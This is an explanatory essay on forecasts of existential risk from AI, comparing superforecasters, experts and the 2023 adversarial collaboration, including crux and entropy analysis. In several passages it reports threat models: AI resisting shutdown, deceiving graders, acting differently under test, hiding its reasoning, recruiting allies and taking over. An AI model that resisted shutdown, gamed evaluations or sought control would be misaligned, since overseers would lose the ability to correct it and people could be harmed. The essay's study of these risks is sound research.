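The estimate also depends on how the forecaster divides up the cases. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so for inventions he used the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event to the count of zero. He applied it both to single inventions and to whole categories of them. His lowest figure, 0.61%, comes from counting 81 harmless cases, and his highest comes from counting about seven. Dividing the same history into fewer cases therefore makes the estimated risk about ten times as high.

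The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For the species class, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but the geometric mean is 0.52%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a very low figure reduces it sharply, while an ordinary average mostly reflects the high ones. For example, 50% and 0.01% have an ordinary average of 25% and a geometric mean of 0.7%.

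The species class can also mislead, because humans stand out partly for how badly other species fared, while many species have been cleverer than their neighbours without wiping them out. Some of Freitas-Groff's figures adjust for this. A worried forecaster can fairly reply that the exceptional case is the relevant one because AI companies are trying to build something exceptional.

He rejects the complaint that such exercises always end in reference class tennis. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that people can see which class they need to defend a high or low estimate. These are good points, but he still chose the weights by his own judgement. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from a cleverer agent with its own plans has little reason to average the extinction of the mammoths with the rate of car recalls.

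The range also covers most of the existing disagreement. It includes the sceptics' 0.12% from the 2023 study and ends just below the worried group's 20%, though those figures were for existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader outcome and a later date. Freitas-Groff still concludes that concern about AI doesn't depend on speculative theory, and that most of the reference classes don't support a better than even chance of doom.

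His estimates were much higher for AI taking control of resources people now have, at 5% to 60%. Humans, after all, have taken over a lot of land without exterminating most of the species that lived there. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so he expects its probability to lie between the two ranges.

### What forecasters said in 2022

In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts estimated the risk from AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports these medians:

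| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity killed | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecasts for 2100 were almost six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and eight times for extinction caused by AI. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would kill everyone and the experts about 25%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Both groups thought extinction was much less likely after a nuclear war, at about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

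The teams' written reasons, including the sceptical ones, were mostly about mechanisms. Sceptical forecasters doubted that AI could kill the millions of people who live in remote places, or would bother to. They expected people to defend themselves, regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. They also saw no reason for it to have hostile intentions. Forecasters with higher estimates thought people would give AI control of critical systems because it would be more efficient. An AI might then attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to survive. It could use biological or nuclear weapons, or disrupt supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

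Both sides appealed to one historical record, that of AI forecasting. Sceptics noted the poor track record of forecasts of advanced AI, while others noted that recent progress had been faster than people predicted. Both can be true, although Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters have since underestimated progress more than experts have.

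Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the groups were still six times apart instead of nine. (The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.)

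The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. These low estimates deserve more weight if people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are, and the top fifth of experts contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this skill came from predicting one another, which may just mean that they know one another well.

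### What the expert panel said in 2026

The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The overall medians come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also reports higher forecasts by AI models, at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

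| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither publication gives the superforecasters' medians for this question, so they don't show whether the gap of 2022 has narrowed.

The experts' median for 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 survey, the XPT, had about 30 AI experts. The 2026 panel is more than ten times as large, and the organisers recruited it separately. The questions were also worded differently, and in 2026 the deaths had to be a direct result of AI.

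Different definitions of catastrophe can produce even larger differences between estimates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Those estimates are far higher than the panel's 0.3% by 2030, but the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

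The expert panel and the superforecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Here the superforecasters' median probability was 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%, and the public's was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

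So the superforecasters don't think AI is harmless. If they still consider a global catastrophe much less likely than the experts do, the two groups must disagree about how often a smaller disaster would become a global one. The experts' medians for 2050 imply that, if there is at least a smaller disaster, the chance of a global catastrophe is about one in thirty. For the superforecasters, it would be about one in a hundred if they still held their 2022 median of 0.73%. A disaster that kills 50 people would have to become more than ten million times as deadly to kill a tenth of humanity, and no past AI disaster has come close to that scale, so there is no record of how often this happens.

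### Higher estimates from mechanisms

Several people who argue mainly from mechanisms give far higher numbers. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI covers much of the planet with factories, then kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones. His estimate covers every way AI could cause extinction, not just this scenario. Pinker has been sceptical of such scenarios since at least 2018.

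Irving (2026) is more worried still. His October TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates a 50% chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone. He thinks an AI would need only four types of skill to do it, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. Companies already train AI for similar abilities.

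Irving says the 50% isn't precise, and that he uses it to emphasise how many basic questions nobody has answered. As in Lohn's example, the estimate depends on how people treat what they don't know, so a sceptic could accept everything he says about those questions and still reach a much lower number.

Irving does have evidence that training can produce unexpected behaviour. Around 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed acceptable, but it would write racist poems. He expects a larger and more dangerous shift when AI becomes more capable than the people who supervise it, because all the evidence of good behaviour will have come from weaker systems.

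Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his warning of a "high risk" that AI will take over within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate of about 10% for the next year.

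Paul Christiano's argument is about how companies train AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his concern that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the systems are learning to trick the graders. He told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping such a system under control.

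These numbers aren't directly comparable with the panel's, because people could survive a takeover, though Christiano thinks many would probably die. But if only one takeover in ten killed a tenth of humanity, his 50% estimate would imply a 5% chance of catastrophe by late 2029, five times the panel's median for 2030 even assuming rapid progress.

Much of this difference is about timing. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Irving said in June that superintelligence might arrive in two to three years. But faster progress can't account for the whole difference. Even when the experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030, their median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 10%. Irving's estimate for extinction, a worse outcome, was five times as high.

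### Whether smaller disasters would be enough warning

The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident.

The hopeful view has good precedents. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the US Congress passed a much stricter drug law in 1962. But warnings don't always work. NASA kept flying the shuttle after finding damaged seals on flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

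Irving and Christiano give reasons to think AI is a harder case than either. A drug doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it, but *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's point that AI systems can notice a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Christiano also thinks an AI that was resisting control could recruit human allies and confuse people about what was happening. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the company that built it or the government itself.

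Irving worries about the lessons people would learn from a small failure. When an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a serious failure of control may be impossible to reverse. A repair that works on today's systems might also fail on much more capable ones. The racist poems are a mild example of the hopeful case. The model wasn't trying to hide anything, so the researchers saw the problem and could change the training.

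Disagreement on this point alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the XPT. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century if nobody reacted to warnings. One thinks a smaller disaster would come first in 90% of those cases, and that governments would then prevent the catastrophe 90% of the time. That leaves a risk of 1.9%. The other thinks a smaller disaster would come first in only 50% of cases, and that governments would then prevent the catastrophe only 20% of the time. That leaves a risk of 9%, almost five times as high.

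Governments may not need a disaster before they act. In one survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models. The order was quick compared with responses to earlier technologies, but it limited who could use the models and didn't stop the company from training stronger ones.

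## What happened when the two sides tried to persuade each other

For four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, for people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. It offered them prizes for explaining their views well to each other. Williams reports that 169 people took part, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, about how the tournament worked.

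In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read what the other teams had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words in total.

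Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for 2100, so they asked people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say about the long-range questions, and rewarded good predictions.

There is some evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers improves their forecasts. Karger describes an experiment in which 500 members of the public forecast without a reward, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. But the experiment used questions whose answers were soon known, on which superforecasters have a good record, and nobody has a record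 of forecasting extinction. In any case, the tournament's headline figures are the participants' own opinions, for which they earned nothing.

### Both groups became less worried

By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

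There was a little movement on AI, where the two groups had been furthest apart:

| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

Both groups became less worried. The superforecasters lowered their estimate, moving away from the experts' higher one. The gap still halved in percentage points because the experts' estimate, which started higher, fell further.

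Shared good news could have narrowed the gap without either side persuading the other. If both groups had read the same reassuring story and halved their odds of extinction, the experts would have gone from 6% to about 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to about 0.25%, shrinking the gap from 5.5 points to 2.8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts may have responded to news about growing attention to AI safety. He put little weight on the convergence, partly because the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months talking to each other.

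Dropouts also make the change hard to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen even if everyone who stayed had kept the same estimate. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much, and that the final medians are close to what a full group would have given. He may be right about the final medians, but he accepts that the dropouts are a bigger problem for measuring change.

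Whether the remaining gap is large depends on how the estimates are used. A government that multiplied each estimate by the number of deaths to decide how much to spend on prevention would get one answer eight times the other. A government that only wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be below 5% could be satisfied with either estimate.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Several participants blamed the format. One pointed out that superforecasters and experts had already been working for months by the time they met, and that nobody had to keep posting. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on a subject this complicated, and had wanted to set up calls. A third recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Each team had about a dozen people, most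 of them anonymous.

Karger read the exchanges as they happened. He thought some were excellent, with people conceding that they had forgotten an important fact. Others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. They would keep arguing without making progress.

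Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation. They think people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people would be about the distant future.

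The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate may make much the same predictions for the next two years as someone who expects slow progress, because exponential growth looks nearly flat at first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions it covered. The second finding is better evidence of bias, but it concerns what people believed about each other, and someone can misjudge other people's opinions of AI without being wrong about AI.

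Karger and colleagues say the lack of change in participants' views would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners. It would be less puzzling if such reasoners started with different priors and learned little new, which is roughly what happened. To test whether participants were seeking evidence that confirmed their views, the organisers would have had to vary how soon people expected feedback on the same question.

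Selection probably explains more about where the two groups started. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than forecast them. If both extremes did not take part, the full disagreement may be wider than the one in the tournament.

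One reader of the results suggested that joining a long forecasting tournament is a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities. Selection also can't easily explain why months of discussion made so little difference, unless the tournament attracted people who rarely change their minds.

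Participants who gave a high estimate for one risk, such as AI, also tended to give high estimates for the others, such as pathogens and nuclear weapons. This counts against any explanation that is only about AI, such as a disagreement over how language models work. A difference of method could produce the pattern, because a person who trusts causal arguments can apply them to any new danger. So could a general belief that society is fragile, or a reluctance to write down very small numbers. Karger points out that the risks may also be connected, since someone who expects AI to help people make weapons would raise several estimates at once.

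### Eight weeks on AI alone

The 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which people with opposing views agree on what to investigate and what would change their minds. Its organisers tried to answer some of the complaints about the XPT by limiting the study to AI, arranging video calls, and bringing outside experts into some of the calls. The sceptics had given very low estimates of AI risk in that tournament. Critics had said that the tournament's experts were not the best people to make the case for concern, so staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried participants.

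The eleven sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the eleven worried participants spent a median of 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

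Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. Scott Alexander had suggested this about the XPT, where people discussed AI for a couple of months in between a dozen other topics. Rosenberg and colleagues found "moderate evidence" against it, because the participants had spent many hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards.

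Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought the groups together, but nobody has tried, so there is no evidence either way. Thirty-one hours over eight weeks, or about four hours a week, is not much for a question this hard. Being able to summarise an argument is also a fairly low bar, because a person can describe every step correctly and still give the argument far too little or too much weight. Still, simple misunderstanding looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement.

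Few adversarial collaborations end with one side giving in. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's idea held. The participants in 2023 couldn't run a study like that, because no experiment can test whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

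### What a crux is worth

The second explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. This would have been the most convenient answer, because events by 2030 would then show who was right. The participants looked for cruxes, questions about future events whose answers would change their estimates of the risk from AI. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was, and how high they would put the risk if it happened and if it didn't.

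Rosenberg and colleagues scored the cruxes in two ways. One was the *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate would stay at 3% whether or not that happened, so the question has a value of information of zero for her.

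A standard way to put a number on this is to measure how much uncertainty the answer would remove. Information theorists measure the uncertainty in a probability p by its *entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 100% and highest when p is 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy once the answer is known:

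VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all the uncertainty, so no question can be worth more than H(P(U)). At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as this oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of what that means, and the entropy formula gives figures in the same range:

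| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Average entropy afterwards | 0.769 | 0.073 |
| Share of the uncertainty removed | 5% | 9% |

These reactions are larger than "5–10%" suggests. The worried participant's estimate would fall by three-quarters if the crux happened, and the sceptic's would more than triple, so the participants were willing to learn from events.

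The *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer would change the gap between two people, a and b. If q is the probability that the crux happens, the gap they should expect afterwards is:

Expected gap = q × |Pₐ(U given C) − P_b(U given C)| + (1 − q) × |Pₐ(U given not C) − P_b(U given not C)|

The value of discrimination is the present gap minus the expected gap. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a *convergent crux* if the expected gap is smaller than the present one, and a *divergent crux* if it is larger.

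The question whose answer was expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

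### Why the best crux does so little

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the two people agree about q, the probability of the event. Each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by q, so the average difference between their later estimates must equal the difference now. The expected gap then can't shrink, however much they both care about the answer. A question can bring two consistent people closer in expectation only if they already disagree about how likely the event is.

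They did disagree about the METR question. Karger says the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, and would have gone from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened. The table combines his figures with invented ones for a worried participant, chosen to produce roughly the gap that Rosenberg and colleagues report:

| | Chance of the finding | Estimate now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
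| Worried participant | 31% | 22.8% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 26.8 | 20.5 |

If METR finds the abilities, the gap widens by about four percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold and the ratio between the two estimates drops from 228 to 28. If METR doesn't find them, the gap narrows by about two points. If the chance that METR finds them is 16%, the midpoint of the two people's probabilities, the expected gap is 21.5 points.

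The expected gap also depends on who is right about how likely the crux is. If the worried participant's 31% is correct, the expected gap is about 22.5 points, almost the same as the current gap. If the sceptic's 1% is correct, the expected gap is about 20.6 points, 9% less than the current gap. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to study this directly by working out how far each side would move if the other were right about how likely the cruxes are.

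In the XPT, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments. This makes near-term events a poor way to settle the argument, because they will not surprise one side much more than the other. The institute similarly argues that a single question is unlikely to remove much of a large disagreement because, if it could, the two sides would already disagree less.

The cruxes also show that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The worried group mostly wanted to know how well researchers were doing at *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another of its best cruxes was whether major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year by 2030, perhaps because governments would then rush to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about whether people developed new lethal technologies and whether AI systems did harm by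 seeking power. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them. A sceptic could therefore see AI improve very quickly, as predicted, without becoming much more worried.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. People may treat a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign that surprising evidence has turned up, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is a more likely explanation than tribal loyalty. Using other people's opinions this way is sensible, but a group may be slow to change its view if everyone in it is waiting for the others.

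### Near-agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial evidence for the third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the long run. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

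The two sides almost agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to at least one of several terrible outcomes, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction caused by AI (deliberately, by accident or through misuse), the loss of half the human population because AI had the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

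A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% chance the sceptics gave to an existential catastrophe in that period. The sceptics must therefore have expected most of the danger to come after 2100, to take a milder form, or both. We can't tell which from the near-agreement, because the question changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes.

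The two groups came closest to agreeing about the next thousand years, even though nobody in the study will find out what happens. This fits poorly with the idea that people drift towards extreme views when feedback is remote. The groups may have been guessing, and almost anything could happen over such a long period. But if remote feedback were the main cause of their disagreement, we would expect them to be further apart over a thousand years than over 77.

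Some of the other long-range answers are hard to interpret, such as the sceptics' date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future. One reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute whether this would include cases where people willingly handed decisions to AI advisers that served them well, or gradually turned themselves into something like AI. Two forecasters could give very different dates because they imagined different events.

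The sceptics also didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the overall risk was far too high given what was at stake. People who cite the 0.12% as proof that there is nothing to worry about are therefore claiming more than many of the people who produced it did.

### Trust in long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is at least partly true, citing the sceptics' assumption of slow change and their distrust of long theoretical arguments.

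The METR question is an example of this. Most of the sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments, such as the argument that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, but they would have taken a real demonstration seriously. The worried group would have learned less from a demonstration, because they had already accepted much of the argument. They would have learned something if none had appeared, because several years of progress without these abilities would suggest that the theory was wrong or that the danger was further off.

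The two groups disagreed about how much an argument can establish before anyone has tested it, so they could look at the same evidence and each behave sensibly by its own standards. More argument is unlikely to settle that disagreement, which may be the best explanation of why eight weeks of arguing achieved so little.

A person's estimate of a risk can affect how much they trust an argument about it, as well as the other way around. Most people check an argument more carefully when its conclusion strikes them as absurd. Someone who already thinks human extinction is very unlikely will look for the weak step in a ten-step argument, probably find one, and then say that long arguments are unreliable. Someone who already finds extinction plausible may not look as hard.

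The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether the difference appears in debates about other subjects, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments are more or less accurate. It also noticed that the sceptics answered emails more readily and were more likely to meet deadlines, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group would score higher on openness to experience. Traits like these could affect both a person's method and their estimate, even if the method had no effect on the estimate.

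### Arguments on a podcast

Researchers can also study the dispute without running a tournament. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose guests include many scientists and technologists. The models sorted the premises of each argument into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared 87 optimistic arguments about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and looked for premises that could not both be true.

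Many of these conflicts follow from other conflicts. Two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve will also disagree about whether safety researchers have enough time. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a *root* if it would remain after the others had been settled. They compared the share of roots of each kind with how common that kind of premise was in the arguments:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
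|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitions make up the rest.) The guests talked about facts more than anything else, but mostly disagreed about causes and about what would happen.

One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI forever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could limit the damage from a bad one. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

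Koçak and colleagues count the last of these as a factual disagreement, but neither man disputes that people found countermeasures in the past. They disagree about whether those cases belong in the same reference class as superintelligent AI, which is the reference class problem again. Some of the 19% of disagreements labelled as factual may therefore be about which precedents apply. Sorting premises into these five kinds doesn't separate people who count past cases from people who reason about mechanisms.

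After Koçak and colleagues adjusted for topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises. This is evidence against the view that one side argues from history and the other from theory. Yampolskiy, for example, argues that permanent safety would require software with no bugs, and he appeals to history when he says that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of them indefinitely. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic arguments had slightly more premises on average (5.85) than optimistic ones (5.47). That difference is far too small to explain a hundredfold difference in probability, though the guests were speaking and may have left out steps that they would include in writing.

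Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 study independently supports their conclusion that the dispute is not mainly about values. That support is fairly weak, because the 2023 participants were estimating the probability of events that nearly everyone would consider terrible, so differences in values had little chance to affect their answers. The podcast analysis includes a better check. When the same models examined arguments about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements they found were about values, so the models can detect moral disagreements when people have them.

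The analysis is limited because one interviewer chose all the guests, and because the reasons people give in public may not be why they hold their beliefs. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments extracted from what the guests said and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the models' later judgements about which disagreements were roots.

### Does the method cause the estimate?

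In both of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, participants already had a method and an estimate when they arrived. The sceptics in 2023 trusted long arguments less and had lower estimates, but the organisers had chosen them because of their low estimates. Nobody asked a sceptic to spend a month building causal models, or a worried participant to spend one collecting precedents, and then checked whether their estimates had changed. The pairing of method and estimate can also be reversed, as in the dispute over flu research, where the alarmed side relied on the accident record.

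The institute's closest thing to an experiment was a survey of several hundred members of the public, which it ran alongside the tournament. At first, their median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both were between the estimates of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events and asked again. Their medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

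The first of these is a drop by a factor of 600,000 from reading a short list, whereas months of argument in the XPT changed the experts' median by a factor of two. It would still be a mistake to prefer the lower numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest probability that remained, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". As one reader of the results pointed out, people are used to hearing percentages for ordinary events and odds of one in a million for lotteries, so the form of the question may suggest what sort of answer to give.

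One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who already had opinions about these risks, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that nobody had tested for the effect in either group. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because if the way of asking changed the superforecasters' answers by a factor of ten and the experts' by a factor of two, it could create or remove most of the difference between them on AI.

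The list gave people a feel for small numbers, but it was not really an outside view because its events had nothing to do with extinction and so provided no reference class. To test whether the starting method affects forecasts, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of forecasters with no settled opinion to start from past cases and half to start from a causal chain, giving everyone the same information and answer scale. If the two halves ended up a hundredfold apart, the method would be the cause. If they ended up close together, the sceptics and the worried group probably chose their methods to suit what they already believed, or something else about them explains both their methods and their beliefs.

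## How each method has done where outcomes are known

Another way to compare the two sides is to check their past forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, also answered questions about the next few years. If the people with low estimates of catastrophe had done clearly better on those short-term questions, that would be a reason to trust their forecasts for 2100 too.

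Before the results were known, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred the superforecasters' estimates of biological risk to the experts', partly because generalists had a better record than experts in a few other studies, though it called this evidence "scant".

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

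The experts did better on AI, though. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
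| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

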